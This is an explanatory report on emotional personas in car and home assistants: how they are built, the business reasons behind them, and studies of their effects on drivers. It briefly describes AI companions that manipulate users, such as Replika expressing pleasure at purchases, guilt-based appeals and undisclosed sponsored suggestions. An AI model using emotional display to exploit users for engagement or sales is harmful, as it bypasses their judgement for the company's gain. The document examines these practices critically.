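# Simulated emotion in car and home assistants: why companies build it, what it does to users, and what the law requires them to disclose

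## Assistants that display emotion and assistants that read it

Car and home assistants are programs that people talk to when they want a route, a song, a warmer room or an answer to a question. Many now have an emotional persona, a lasting character with a name, a manner and a range of simulated emotions. A machine simulates emotion when it uses words, tone of voice, facial animation or gesture to present itself as having a feeling. NOMI, the assistant in cars from the Chinese maker NIO, has an emotional persona, as do the Mercedes-Benz assistant and Alexa, Amazon's home assistant. Some assistants also perform emotion inference, which means estimating what a person feels from voice, face, body signals or words.

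Suppose a driver sighs on the way home, and the assistant says in a soft voice that it is sorry the day was hard and suggests a coffee stop at the next exit. The apology and the soft voice are a display of emotion. The assistant has also inferred from the sigh that the driver had a hard day, which may be wrong, since people also sigh at traffic. The driver may feel comforted, watched, or slightly obliged to accept the suggestion. Causing a feeling in the user is called elicitation.

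Display, detection and elicitation of emotion can each occur without the others. A navigation system that apologises after every failed search displays regret without estimating anyone's emotions. A cabin camera can log an angry face while the car stays silent. Elicitation can occur even if no designer intended it. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) separates humanlikeness, which the people who build a product choose, from anthropomorphism, which takes place in the user. Its example of anthropomorphism without humanlike design is the happy or sad face that people see in a pair of headlights.

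Assistants can also display emotion to evoke it in users. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that an app that simulates distress triggers the user's urge to look after someone. This adds to the user's own wish for comfort, so the user has two reasons to stay. The argument concerns apps that people open for company. Drivers mostly want to get somewhere, so a car assistant that displays sadness may affect them much less.

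### From a sigh to a sympathetic voice

The simplest talking assistant is a chain of separate programs, which engineers call a cascade. Speech recognition turns the driver's words into text, a large language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. A driver's sigh is lost at the first step because the transcript contains only words. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese retailer JD.com on its voice system, describes the loss of emotion, intonation and hesitation at this step as irreversible.

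Reading the driver's mood is optional. *FireRedChat* (2025) presents two builds of one voice system: a cascade that works from transcripts, and a version in which a single model processes the audio directly and can detect emotion as well as words. A cascade can still guess the driver's mood from remarks such as "what a day", without analysing the voice. The difference between using words and using the voice matters in European law, where the term "emotion recognition system" covers only inference from biometric data.

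Assistants can also read emotion through a camera. *A holistic perception system of internal and external monitoring* (Gkillas, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs entirely on a computer inside a small electric vehicle, with no connection to the cloud. Software sorts the driver's face into seven expressions, including happy and neutral, and takes a majority vote over successive readings to smooth out momentary errors. When the result changes markedly, or when the system detects a distraction or a sound such as a horn, it sends a short prompt to a language model and a synthetic voice speaks the answer, even if the driver has said nothing. The expression software was right 72.9% of the time on a standard benchmark of labelled faces, and the team had not tuned it for the cabin.

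People also find it hard to read emotion from the voice, especially without context. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) played the same sentence in different tones and asked people and models which of two replies fitted the tone. Guessing would give 50%. The median human listener got 63%, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got 65% when instructed to attend to emotion and 55% otherwise. In longer conversations, where the right reply depended on when and why the user had become frustrated, the median listener reached 90% and no model reached 55%. The models tested are no longer the newest, and they were judging other systems' replies, not holding a conversation themselves.

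Voice models are much better at finding sympathetic words than at detecting emotion in a voice. In *EchoMind*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave twelve voice models neutral sentences with 39 kinds of vocal and background cue, such as a sigh. Most of the replies sounded natural, but the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, averaged only 3.4 out of 5 for taking the voice into account. It scored 4.5 when the researchers told it what the cue was, so it mainly had trouble detecting the cue, not responding to it. The leading models did worse on human recordings than on synthetic speech. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) warns that models that learned emotion from acted speech often do much worse on spontaneous, noisy speech, the kind found in cars.

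The language model then receives persona instructions from its maker, ordinary text that sets a name, a manner and perhaps a rule such as "be warm, be brief, offer a break on long drives". A memory adds notes from earlier trips, for instance that this driver likes coffee and finishes late on Thursdays. The model can also call other software, here a map search for a café. It uses all this to produce the words that best suit the character it has to play. After a sigh, a warm character is likely to say "I'm sorry the day was hard", and the model doesn't need to feel sorrow to produce that sentence.

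In JD.com's system, the model first estimates the speaker's age, gender and emotional state and generates written reasoning about them. It then produces a reply and an instruction for how to speak it, such as slowly and at low volume. It can also insert markers for ten vocal events, including laughter and sighs. Without an instruction, the speech software picks a tone to suit the text, so the voice can sound sympathetic even when the system has measured nothing about the user. Because recording one speaker in every mood would have been expensive, the engineers took emotional performances from films and other media and converted them into the assistant's voice.

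An animated face, if the assistant has one, moves in time with the speech. Carmakers can rent most of these parts together. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview*, a page for software developers, describes speech that adapts to the user's expression (which Google calls "affective dialog"), an avatar that moves with the voice, control over when the model speaks, and links to other software. It lists vehicles among the suggested uses.

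### Why people respond socially to machines

In the 1990s the Stanford researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues reported that people follow the same social rules with computers as with one another, a finding they called "computers are social actors". In a 1994 experiment, students took a lesson from a desktop computer, which then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the lesson on that same computer gave kinder ratings than those who used an identical one in the next room (5.6 versus 4.5 on the study's index). The computer had no voice or face and did not call itself "I". According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), such effects appeared even in people who denied that computers deserve social treatment.

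The 1994 experiment had ten people in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and found no politeness effect, with both groups giving 5.7. Heyselaar suspects that the effect occurs with new technology and wears off, and notes that others found it with a voice navigation system in 2005 and with Alexa, but not with robots in 2021. Heyselaar also suggests that the participants may have been polite in both rooms, because people now assume that all computers share data.

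*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the failed replication but expects chatbots to produce the effect because they are newer and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. Voice probably strengthens the effect. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) cites research in which synthetic speech gave a stronger sense of a person than text did, even among users who knew it was artificial. However, *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites evidence that politeness declines faster over a conversation with an AI than over one between people. Households keep a car for years, and buyers who like an assistant's persona in the showroom may respond to it differently after a few years.

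### How an emotional persona can earn money

A company can profit from a persona in several ways, and they do not all reward the same behaviour:

- Sale of the device. A likeable character may help to sell the car or the speaker. The money arrives before the first real conversation.
- Subscription. The owner pays monthly for the assistant, or for a better version of it.
- Purchases. The user buys extras for the character, such as outfits or voices, or orders goods through it, and the company takes a share.
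- Advertising. A café chain pays to have its branch come up when the driver sighs.
- Data. People may tell a sympathetic listener more, and the company can use what it learns to improve the product or to aim its offers.
- Loyalty. An owner who is fond of the character, and whose habits it has stored, has a reason to buy the next car from the same maker.

The evidence that displaying emotion helps with any of this is mixed. Díaz and colleagues cite studies in which humanlike language in chatbots raised people's intention to buy, and others in which humanlike design disappointed or unsettled them. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025) says that users trust an emotionally attuned system more, stay longer and disclose more. However, it is a position paper, and its example is an early virtual character called Zara, not a product in a car.

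The use of displayed emotion to sell is most obvious in companion apps. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that the companion in the app Replika stands in the background of the subscription screen and expresses pleasure when the user buys things for it. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened a study of companies that offer such companions. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* asks how they "monetize user engagement". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the agency wants details on methods that include subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising.

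Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in minutes, messages, sessions or return visits. Satisfaction is how pleased they are with it, and benefit is whether using it leaves them better off. A driver who talks to the car's assistant for an hour every evening is highly engaged and may be very satisfied, but whether the habit benefits the driver depends on what it replaces. An assistant that finds the right exit in four seconds helps the driver while adding little to engagement.

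*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) notes that advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases all benefit from longer engagement. Car sales do not, at least not directly, and each conversation after the sale adds to the carmaker's computing costs. A carmaker that earns its money from sales therefore has less reason than an app company to prolong conversations, unless it adds a subscription or sells advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) observes that a sponsored suggestion may suit the user less well, and that users may trust an answer less if they suspect commercial influence. It also cites a survey in which some users said advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation, and a persona with a memory depends on personalisation.

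The coffee suggestion can have a commercial motive without being manipulative. Persuasion gives people reasons they can examine and reject, such as "You have been driving for three hours and there is a café in two kilometres." Manipulation bypasses their judgement, for example through guilt or a false impression, as in "I'd be so sad if you didn't take a break." *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) places companion apps in a longer history of deceptive patterns, interface designs that use psychological pressure to extract money, time or data. One of the older patterns is confirmshaming, in which the button for "no" implies that the user has let somebody down. Many cases fall between persuasion and manipulation. Giving a true and useful reason in a sympathetic tone is ordinary courtesy, but it becomes harder to defend if the café has paid for the suggestion and the driver does not know.

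### Four things a company could disclose

The coffee exchange leaves four facts that the company knows and the driver may not.

| What the company discloses | How it might sound in the car |
|---|---|
| The user is dealing with a machine (a machine notice) | "I'm an AI, not a person." |
| Its feelings are simulated | "I don't feel sorry. My makers designed me to talk this way." |
| It is reading the user's emotions | "I estimate your mood from your voice and the cabin camera." |
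| The persona serves a sale | "The café pays for this suggestion." |

A notice that the assistant is a machine is the least informative of these disclosures in a car, where hardly anyone thinks they are talking to a person. It is more useful on a telephone line or in a text chat, where a human could be at the other end. Drivers who know the assistant is a machine may also still have only a vague idea of what its sympathy consists of. Chavan and colleagues therefore ask for both a machine notice and clear labels on simulated emotion. They add that neither may be enough, since people who are fully aware of what they are talking to still become attached. Díaz and colleagues likewise cite psychological research in which people kept anthropomorphising a system after receiving explicit information about it.

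Drivers will find it harder to discover on their own that a car infers their emotions than that it displays emotion. If the assistant says something kind after the driver sighs, it may have detected the driver's mood through a microphone or camera, or it may have used a stock phrase that happened to fit. A car that says nothing kind may still be recording the driver's moods. Without disclosure, the driver has no reason to look for the switch that turns the feature off.

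The assistant's sales role is the fact most likely to change what the driver does next, because it affects whether the advice is good. It is also the hardest to explain in one sentence. A "sponsored" label can cover a café that paid for its place, but there is no single suggestion to label when the company chose a warm manner because warm assistants keep more subscribers.

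## Dashboard companions from NIO and Mercedes-Benz

NIO has been open about why NOMI, the assistant it began developing in 2015, has a warm manner. Ted Li, an associate vice president of product management, told Automotive Interiors World that NIO had started from the relationship "between a brand and the user" and wanted it to last a lifetime. NIO's *The History Behind NOMI* (2021) gives the aim as "emotional connection and attachment throughout the whole vehicle life".

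### NOMI's head, memory and price

In many NIO cars, the voice assistant NOMI has a head, a small ball with an animated face that sits on top of the dashboard. Two motors turn it from side to side and tilt it up and down. The designers studied film animation so that feelings would seem to drive the movements. NIO's founder, William Li, had objected that drivers of other cars had to shout into thin air, whereas people normally look at each other when they talk. The team also considered a figure that would pop up on a screen and vanish again, but felt it would be poor company.

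NOMI's designers at first worried that an object that both moved and talked would alarm people, and they considered limiting it to gestures and sounds. They gave it speech after concluding that a silent NOMI would be cute but of little use. They also didn't let it operate the controls that matter most for safety. For example, a child in the back seat could not change the driving mode by voice, because the mode alters the pedals and the steering.

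NIO calls the software behind NOMI its "emotion engine", but none of the components it lists in the 2021 description estimates what the driver feels. They are the usual steps from speech recognition to a spoken reply. The early NOMI simulated emotion through its movements and voice.

In April 2024 NIO added a large language model to its NOMI assistant and named the result NOMI GPT. *Nomi GPT* (Andrews, 2024) describes a short-term memory for recent conversation and a long-term memory for the user's family, friends and preferences. NIO said that the assistant's personality would grow through companionship with its users. According to Evannie's *NIO launches NOMI GPT large model*, drivers could also ask NOMI to invent new expressions. At the launch, NIO was still internally testing a component that combines cameras, microphones and vehicle sensors to perceive the cabin, and planned to put it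 in cars later that year.

The assistant comes with every NIO car, but the head can cost extra. Andrews gives the Chinese price as 4,900 yuan, about $700. In a Greek price list of July 2025, NIO (2025) offered the head, under the name NOMI Mate, for €800 including tax on four models. The cheapest of these cars cost €64,900, so the head added a little over 1% to its price. Because the option adds a face to an assistant the car already has, its price is the closest thing to a market price for displayed emotion, though some buyers may simply want the gadget.

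### The owners who lost their cat

NIO's favourite example of NOMI's sympathy comes from its annual customer event in December 2019. NIO's *Artificial Intelligence with Warmth, Empathy, Sympathy and Human Elements* (2020) describes a couple who adopted a disabled cat named Jin and often drove it to the vet. On these trips NOMI learned what music they played and what they bought by voice command. NIO says that after Jin died, NOMI recognised the couple's grief from messages they had shared with it, sent them a condolence gift and played the music they used to hear with Jin in the car. The husband was so grateful that he renamed his assistant Jin, and NIO made a film of the story.

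The system inferred the owners' grief from their words. NIO mentions no analysis of their voices or faces, and grief is easy to infer from messages about a dead pet. Choosing the music also required a record of where the couple drove and what they listened to on the way.

NOMI displayed very little emotion in the ordinary sense. NIO does not describe a sad face, a softer voice or a spoken "I'm sorry". The sympathy came through the gift and the music, and a condolence gift implies a sender who cares. NIO also does not explain how a dashboard assistant in 2019 chose a present and had it delivered. If employees helped, the owner credited the machine with kindness that came partly from people.

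The owner's gratitude and the new name show that a driver can become attached to a car's assistant, as NIO intended. But this is one case, and NIO picked it for publicity. The couple had also told the assistant about their loss before it did anything for them, so they may have been more inclined than most owners to treat it as a companion.

### The Mercedes-Benz star and its successors

Mercedes-Benz took its own emblem as the character. In January 2024, at CES, the annual electronics show in Las Vegas, Mercedes-Benz (2024) presented the MBUX Virtual Assistant (MBUX is the company's system of screens and voice control). It gave the assistant four "personality traits":

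- Natural: the driver can talk to it with or without first saying "Hey Mercedes".
- Predictive: it makes suggestions based on the driver's habits and the situation.
- Personal: the driver can adjust it through a menu of options.
- Empathetic: it has a more emotional synthetic voice with several speaking styles.

The first three are conveniences that an assistant with a flat voice could offer equally well. For the fourth, the company promised that the voice "generates a sense of empathy", a claim about the listener's impression.

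The assistant appeared on the screen as a "living" star that used movement, brightness and colour to express moods ranging from calm to excited and "even sensitive". Other animations showed when the assistant was listening, thinking or about to give a warning. The listening animation shows what the assistant is actually doing, so the driver knows when to speak, while an excited star gives the driver no information about the state of the car or the software.

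Mercedes-Benz's technology chief, Markus Schäfer, promised a car that would know its driver "like never before", but that knowledge covered the driver's habits and circumstances. The company did not say that the assistant would estimate the driver's mood, so the star could look sensitive when the driver was cheerful.

By April 2026 drivers could choose among three avatars. Mercedes-Benz's *The new MBUX generation and the MBUX Virtual Assistant* (2026) lists them as the star; a human-like figure that forms out of a cloud of stars; and a playful character with an expressive face. The company says the face allows "an even stronger connection on a personal level". The assistant can now hold longer conversations, with a short-term memory and several AI programs that share the work. The factsheet describes animations for speaking, listening, processing and carrying out an action, but not the moods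 of 2024. Mercedes-Benz may have dropped the moods or left them out of a short summary.

The same factsheet covers the electric C-Class, which also greets its owner "like a trusted friend" with a sequence of lights, sounds and screen animations. A separate goodbye sequence begins once the car is parked and does nothing to encourage the driver to stay.

Parts suppliers sell emotion inference, which these Mercedes-Benz documents do not describe. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *At CES, auto and tech companies transform cars into proactive companions* (2026) reports that Gentex, a supplier of cabin sensors, demonstrated cameras meant to detect whether a driver is drowsy, eating or angry. Gentex product director Brian Brackenbury said that the carmaker decides how the car reacts and that the system deletes video frames after processing them. At the same show, the chipmaker Nvidia's head of generative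 AI for cars spoke of a car "having a soul", and the supplier Bosch presented a "proactive companion". All three companies sell to carmakers, so their remarks are sales pitches and weak evidence of what drivers want. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, told the newspaper that many of these technologies have real safety benefits, but that cameras and microphones can feel especially invasive in a car because many people regard it as an extension of themselves or their home.

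### The makers' own case

Carmakers say that conversational assistants make driving easier and less distracting. In a podcast summarised by NIO (2024), Olga Khryapchenkova, who leads work on the company's voice assistant, gives the example of drivers who want to know how a feature such as adaptive cruise control works. The owner's manual is complicated and they can't study it while driving, but they can ask NOMI in everyday language. When NIO brought NOMI GPT to Europe, eMove360 relayed the promise that drivers would get answers without taking their eyes off the road or their hands off the wheel. GM (2026) makes the same promise for Google's Gemini assistant in its cars.

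These are good arguments for speech and for a well-informed assistant, but they give little support to simulated emotion, since a neutral voice also leaves the driver's hands free. They even conflict with NIO's reason for giving NOMI a head. William Li wanted drivers to have something to look at while they talk, and a driver who looks at NOMI is not looking at the road. Such glances may be harmless, and drivers may soon stop looking, but NIO offers no measurements of either. Experiments, such as one with a voice from the company Hume AI, can test whether an emotional voice changes how people drive.

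Comfort is a better argument for giving the assistant a personality. NIO wants people to feel that time in the car is not wasted, and Mercedes-Benz speaks of trust between car and driver as well as convenience. Someone who drives alone for two hours a day may well enjoy a cheerful character, but others find it tiresome. In the opinion piece *Yes AI is clever, but I don’t want a conversation*, Barker (2026), editor of the British magazine Auto Express, describes drivers as frustrated with overly complex cabins. A reviewer at the car site Carscoops had never felt the need for a voice assistant in a private car, but found it handy in test cars for entering a destination or choosing music.

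### What carmakers hope to earn

Carmakers have long looked for ways to earn money from cars after selling them. PYMNTS's *AI Is Opening New Revenue Streams for Automakers* (2026) presents AI assistants as one such way. General Motors (GM) has published the most useful figures. Its main digital business is OnStar, a subscription service that began with emergency assistance and now includes Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system.

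Carscoops' *Your Car's New AI Assistant Is Very Friendly*, citing the trade paper Automotive News, reports that GM's software and subscription revenue is on pace to reach $10.5 billion in 2026. But on GM's July earnings call, finance chief Paul Jacobson forecast "more than $3 billion" of realised revenue from this business for the year, according to the transcript in Benzinga's *General Motors Reports Q2 2026 Results* (2026).

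The difference probably comes from deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid for service they have not yet received. If an owner pays $300 in advance for three years of service, GM records $100 as revenue each year and carries the rest as deferred. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that GM expected its deferred software and services revenue to reach about $7.5 billion in 2026. Adding the $3 billion of recognised revenue gives $10.5 billion. If so, the larger figure combines one year's revenue with a balance that GM will record as revenue over several years.

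Even the smaller number matters to GM because the business has high margins and is growing. GM recognised $800 million in revenue from software and services in the second quarter, 20% more than a year earlier, and deferred revenue had risen almost 50% to $6.3 billion. But the recognised revenue was less than 2% of GM's $48 billion total for the quarter. GM's executives credited the growth to new subscribers and Super Cruise.

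A character can also help a carmaker stand out. Andrews used both NOMI and the assistant from NIO's Chinese rival XPeng, and found that XPeng's worked better but NOMI was the most fun because it was personified. Mini has an animated dog called Spike, which it calls a "virtual travel partner", and Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has talked of an assistant that people can speak to like a companion, as Carscoops reports. Stephanie Brinley, an analyst at Mobility Global, expects assistants to influence which models people buy over the next decade.

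Carmakers also compete with Apple and Google for the driver's attention. Apple's CarPlay puts the iPhone's apps and its assistant, Siri, on the car's screen, so the carmaker loses much of its contact with the customer. Google is also a supplier. In 2026, GM began offering Google's Gemini in about 4 million American cars. Drivers sign in to Google's app store and then call up Gemini by saying "Hey Google." *GM to Build It's Own AI in-Dash Assistant* (Walford, 2026) reports that GM's own assistant will work alongside Gemini.

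A persona lets a carmaker use another company's technology and keep its own relationship with the customer. The Mercedes-Benz assistant draws on Google Maps for advice about sights, but drivers hear it from the Mercedes star. NIO uses technology from Microsoft and OpenAI for some of NOMI's answers. If owners grow fond of NOMI, NIO can change suppliers without losing that affection. This motive is an inference from how the companies build their products. Their published reasons are comfort and companionship.

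### Does a friendlier assistant sell more?

Brinley makes the commercial argument most plainly in Carscoops, where she says that carmakers are trying to create services customers will buy, and that people will use an assistant more if it is easier, friendlier and more natural. People who use it often should be more open to the services and subscriptions it offers. She calls the link between friendliness and use "probably an accurate assumption".

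Users had 10 million interactions with NOMI GPT in 76 days after its launch, or about 130,000 a day, according to NIO figures in moomoo's *Tesla's Chinese Rival NIO's NOMI GPT Surpasses 10M Interactions*, which repeats a report by the news site CnEVPost. The assistant had conversations of more than half an hour with 8,747 people, and one user addressed it more than 200 times in a day. So some drivers do talk to their cars at length, but there is no figure for the older NOMI to compare with. The upgrade also brought wider knowledge and a better memory, not just more personality, and people may have come back for the trip planning.

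NIO is well placed to separate these causes because it sells the same assistant with and without a head. If owners with the head talk to NOMI more, the face may be the reason, or talkative people may be more likely to pay for one. NIO could test this by giving the head to randomly chosen buyers, or by switching off its expressions in some cars for a month, and counting the conversations. Brinley's remark needs the same kind of test because it combines ease and friendliness, and ease alone could explain the extra use.

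No data in any of these cases shows that more use leads to more purchases. The subscription growth GM reported in July came before it had released its own AI assistant, so it can't serve as evidence. Even if GM found a link between use and subscriptions, subscribing could be causing the use, because owners who have paid for more features have more to ask the assistant to do.

Evidence that people will pay for the character itself is somewhat better. NIO said in 2021 that most of its users chose to have NOMI in their cars, but gave no percentage. If most buyers still choose the head at €800, NIO earns a modest sum from it at the time of sale, even if they never buy anything through NOMI. The company now advertises a third version of the head as "more lively and lovable", so it evidently still thinks that charm sells cars, which is a much smaller claim than Brinley's.

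### GM's assistant that knows the car

GM is trying to sell its assistant on practical help instead. In October 2026 it announced the OnStar AI Assistant, which will come first to the 2027 Cadillac Lyriq, an electric SUV, through a software update in the following months. The Chevrolet Silverado and GMC Sierra pickups are next. Dnistran reports in *GM's OnStar AI Assistant Debuts In The 2027 Cadillac Lyriq* that the assistant has access to live data such as tyre pressure, charge and projected range. A driver can ask what a warning light means or whether the battery will last to the destination. The assistant responds to the remark "It's getting warm in here" by turning up the cooling.

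GM presented OnStar without a face or moods, and all its examples are practical, though chief executive Mary Barra called it "a true driving partner" and said it would learn drivers' preferences. When the software has no good answer, it can connect the driver to a human OnStar adviser (Perez, *GM Is Turning OnStar Into An AI Assistant For Your Car*), so a driver frightened by a red warning light can get sympathy from a person.

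Access to the car's data can distinguish an assistant from a phone as effectively as a personality can. Paul Waatti of the research firm AutoPacific says in Carscoops that a generic chatbot has general information, while a well-integrated assistant can have access to the car's route, maintenance status and settings. Apple and Google can match that only if the carmaker shares its data. GM includes its assistant in the OnStar subscription, so the assistant can earn money by making the subscription worth keeping, even if drivers talk to it for only a minute a day.

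An assistant can promote products and services without simulating emotion. Carscoops expects future systems to use data about the car and driver to recommend a maintenance visit or even a coffee stop.

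## Two tests of emotional voices in cars

Hume AI sells the Empathic Voice Interface (EVI), a voice system that it advertises as responding to users' emotions. In February 2025 it published results from a four-week study in which people talked to EVI while driving. Its partner was an unnamed automotive company in the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue.

### A plain assistant against a personality

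In *Voice AI for Automotive UX*, Wang describes two versions of the assistant. The utility version gave quick answers about traffic, weather and news. The personality version replied with empathy, encouraged drivers to talk about their feelings and remembered earlier conversations. Over the four weeks, drivers moved from the utility version to the personality version, and Hume also reports large changes in engagement.

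| Version | Preferred it at the start | Preferred it at the end | Relative change in preference | Reported change in engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 40% | 18% | −55% | −55% |
| Personality | 24% | 43% | +79% | +79% |

Hume does not give the relative change in preference, but it can be calculated from the shares. A drop from 40% to 18% is a fall of 55%, and an increase from 24% to 43% is a rise of 79%. These are exactly the engagement figures. Both matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so Hume probably measured preference and then described the change as engagement. If so, the study contains no evidence that anyone talked to the assistant more. The shares also leave out more than a third of the drivers, both at the start and at the end, who may have liked both versions equally or neither.

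Wang does not say how many drivers took part. If there were 30, a rise from 24% to 43% would be a net gain of about six people, which could easily happen by chance. A net gain of 190 among 1,000 drivers would be unlikely to happen by chance.

It is also unclear who used which version. If drivers chose, people who enjoy chatting would have picked the chatty assistant, and their opinion is weak evidence of what everyone else would think. If each driver tried both, the order may have affected their opinions. Drivers who found the personality tiresome may also have left before the final count, which would have raised its share among those who stayed.

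If Hume did count engagement separately, it matters whether it measured how long conversations lasted or how often drivers started them. An assistant that asks how your day went will have longer conversations than one that reads out the weather, even with a driver who would have preferred the weather. A rise in the number of conversations drivers started would be better evidence that they wanted to talk, and more useful to a carmaker that hopes to sell them subscriptions.

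Hume reports no measures of driving, such as glances away from the road or lane drift, so drivers could have liked the personality version and driven worse with it. It also reports no measure of well-being. One participant said that family and friends weren't always free, but "EVI is always there if I need to talk". This constant availability may have been a comfort, or it may have made the participant less likely to call a friend. A month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI, which acts as a friend, examined such effects, but in chat software rather than in cars.

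Even a large, well-run study of these two assistants could not have shown what emotion contributed, because only the personality version had a memory. An assistant that knows which road you take and which team you follow is more useful in the fourth week than in the first, even if it speaks in a monotone. Memory alone should therefore make preference for the personality version grow over time, as it did here. To separate the effects of memory and empathy, Hume would have needed four versions: one with both, one with only memory, one with only empathy, and one with neither.

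Hume has an interest in the result, and its account ends by inviting carmakers to get in touch. A vendor can run an honest study and still choose which studies to publish. The result is still a sign that some drivers grew fonder of an assistant with a personality and a memory. The same might be true of a kitchen speaker, since the drivers used EVI for news, music and company.

### The cheerful and the gloomy passenger

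Twenty years earlier, Clifford Nass, whose experiments on politeness towards computers began this line of research, had helped run a much better documented test. *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State* (Jonsson, Nass and colleagues, 2005) tested whether the emotion in a car's voice affects how people drive, and whether the effect depends on the driver's mood. The team, from Stanford and a Toyota research centre, recruited 40 adults through a temporary employment agency, all of whom had held a driving licence for more than five years.

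To set the participants' mood, the researchers showed half of them about five minutes of short film and television clips on happy themes, and the other half sad or disturbing ones. A questionnaire confirmed that the second group was much more upset, scoring 3.4 on a five-point scale against 1.6 for the first.

Everyone then used a steering wheel and pedals to drive the same course in a PlayStation 2 racing game projected on a large screen. In a recording, a woman introduced herself as Chris, the "Virtual Passenger", and made 36 remarks during the drive, such as asking whether the lanes were a little too narrow and mentioning a lighthouse she was fond of. Her words were the same for everyone, but she sounded energetic and happy for a random half of each mood group and subdued and sad for the other half, which made four groups of about ten people.

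Drivers whose mood matched the voice had less than half as many accidents as the others. Upset drivers did better with the gloomy Chris, and happy drivers did better with the cheerful one. Neither the driver's mood nor the tone of the voice had a significant effect by itself. Matched drivers also talked to Chris more and felt more alert. They tended to respond faster to a horn, the study's measure of attention, but that difference was not statistically significant.

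The accident result is borderline. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means that a difference at least this large would turn up less than one time in twenty if matching had no effect. The paper reports a p-value below 0.05 for accidents, but the statistic it gives, F(1,36) = 4.10, corresponds to a p-value very slightly above 0.05. Whether the value is just above or just below 0.05 matters little, but "less than half as many accidents" sounds far more certain than a result this close to the threshold. With ten people in a group, one or two who are bad at racing games can also change the average a good deal.

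A second paper, *Improving automotive safety by pairing driver emotion and car voice emotion* (2005), also reports the experiment, and later authors cite one or the other. Both papers describe the same design and number of participants, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

### Why matching requires emotion inference

The Stanford and Toyota team used film clips to produce the drivers' moods, so it didn't have to detect them. In ordinary use, a car would have to infer the driver's mood. Because no single voice suited everyone, Jonsson and colleagues conclude that a car voice must "both detect and adapt to a driver's emotion". They also warn against adapting too fast, because a voice that changed with every passing feeling would tire drivers and seem unstable.

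Emotion inference is sometimes wrong, and by the logic of the 2005 result, each error gives the driver a mismatched voice. As a rough illustration, suppose that a mismatch doubles accidents and that a fleet of cars would have 100 accidents if the voice always matched. If drivers are upset on half of their trips, a voice that is always cheerful matches half the time, and the fleet has 150 accidents. A system that identifies the driver's mood correctly three times out of four would reduce that to 125.

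Suppose instead that drivers are upset on only one trip in ten. The permanently cheerful voice then leads to 110 accidents and the system that is right three times out of four leads to 125, so the car would be safer without the emotion inference. The cabin-camera software of Gkillas and colleagues was right roughly three times out of four on its benchmark, though it had to choose among seven expressions rather than two moods.

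Zeng, Alam and Bazilinskyy (2025), in *Enhancing Driver Experience in SAE Level 3 Automated Vehicles*, built an assistant that reacted to emotions detected in the user's face, for cars that can drive themselves under some conditions. In a test with 12 participants, the emotional reactions had no significant effect on overall workload or on acceptance of the assistant. The accuracy of the emotion detection was one of the main problems.

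### Does newer research support the 2005 result?

The closest modern repeat is a randomised trial by Huang, Lv and Qiang (2025), who used a language model to match an assistant's verbal emotions to the driver's. *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) cites the trial for its method but does not give its results. The paper's own experiment, at Virginia Tech, studied empathy rather than matching.

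Bond and colleagues put 40 mostly young drivers in a simulator that moves with the virtual car. Each made three trips of about 15 minutes: one in silence, one with a scripted voice and one with CARA, an assistant based on ChatGPT. Every trip included four unpleasant events, such as a child running into the road or a car behind honking aggressively. After each event, both assistants spoke the same sympathetic line, which an operator played, but only CARA could then hold a conversation.

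Drivers kept to their lane better with CARA, and they accelerated and braked more evenly. The average lane deviation was 0.21 with CARA, and 0.25 both with the scripted voice and in silence. The scripted voice made sympathetic remarks but couldn't converse, and it didn't improve lane keeping, which suggests that CARA's benefit came from the conversation. However, CARA's instructions included examples of empathic replies, so its conversation may also have been warmer than the script.

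The sympathetic voices did not measurably improve drivers' moods. Scores for negative mood were between 19.5 and 19.8 on all three trips. Positive mood was somewhat higher with CARA, but the difference was not statistically significant. Still, 25 of 39 drivers liked CARA best, although it mishandled about 35% of requests, and they reported more emotional trust in it than in the scripted voice. Twelve preferred silence, and two preferred the scripted sympathy. One driver asked CARA whether it could be "less positive". None of the drivers had used ChatGPT's voice while driving, so some of the appeal may have been novelty.

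*Driving with voices* (2025) offers the best recent support for the idea that a car's manner of speaking affects the driver. In this simulator study, 84 people heard reminders from an assistant in different styles and pitches. A style the researchers call "frozen", combined with an alto pitch, caused more stress and mental load. Style affected emotions more than pitch did. A carmaker could act on this by choosing a better voice for everybody, without inferring any driver's emotions.

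### Talking to the car and watching the road

In the 2005 test, the matched drivers talked more and had fewer crashes. If an appealing voice gets people to talk more in real cars, its effect on safety depends partly on how talking affects their driving.

*Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) measured how much talking to Gemini Live, Google's conversational assistant, occupies drivers' minds on public roads in Maryland. A device on the driver's collarbone vibrated every few seconds, and the driver had to press a button each time. People miss more vibrations when their minds are more occupied. Drivers missed 29% when they were only following a map on the screen, 43% during a hands-free phone call, 43% during a longer conversation with Gemini and 52% during a hard memory task.

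The load did not grow during conversations of up to six minutes. Glances at the screen averaged 0.7 seconds or less, well under the two-second limit in American guidelines. The researchers conclude that such assistants are about as demanding as a hands-free call, and cite studies of everyday driving in which such calls did not raise the risk of a crash. Two of the five researchers work for Google. The route avoided motorways, and all the participants already used voice assistants several times a week. Gemini's emotional manner did not vary, so the study does not test whether a sympathetic assistant is more distracting.

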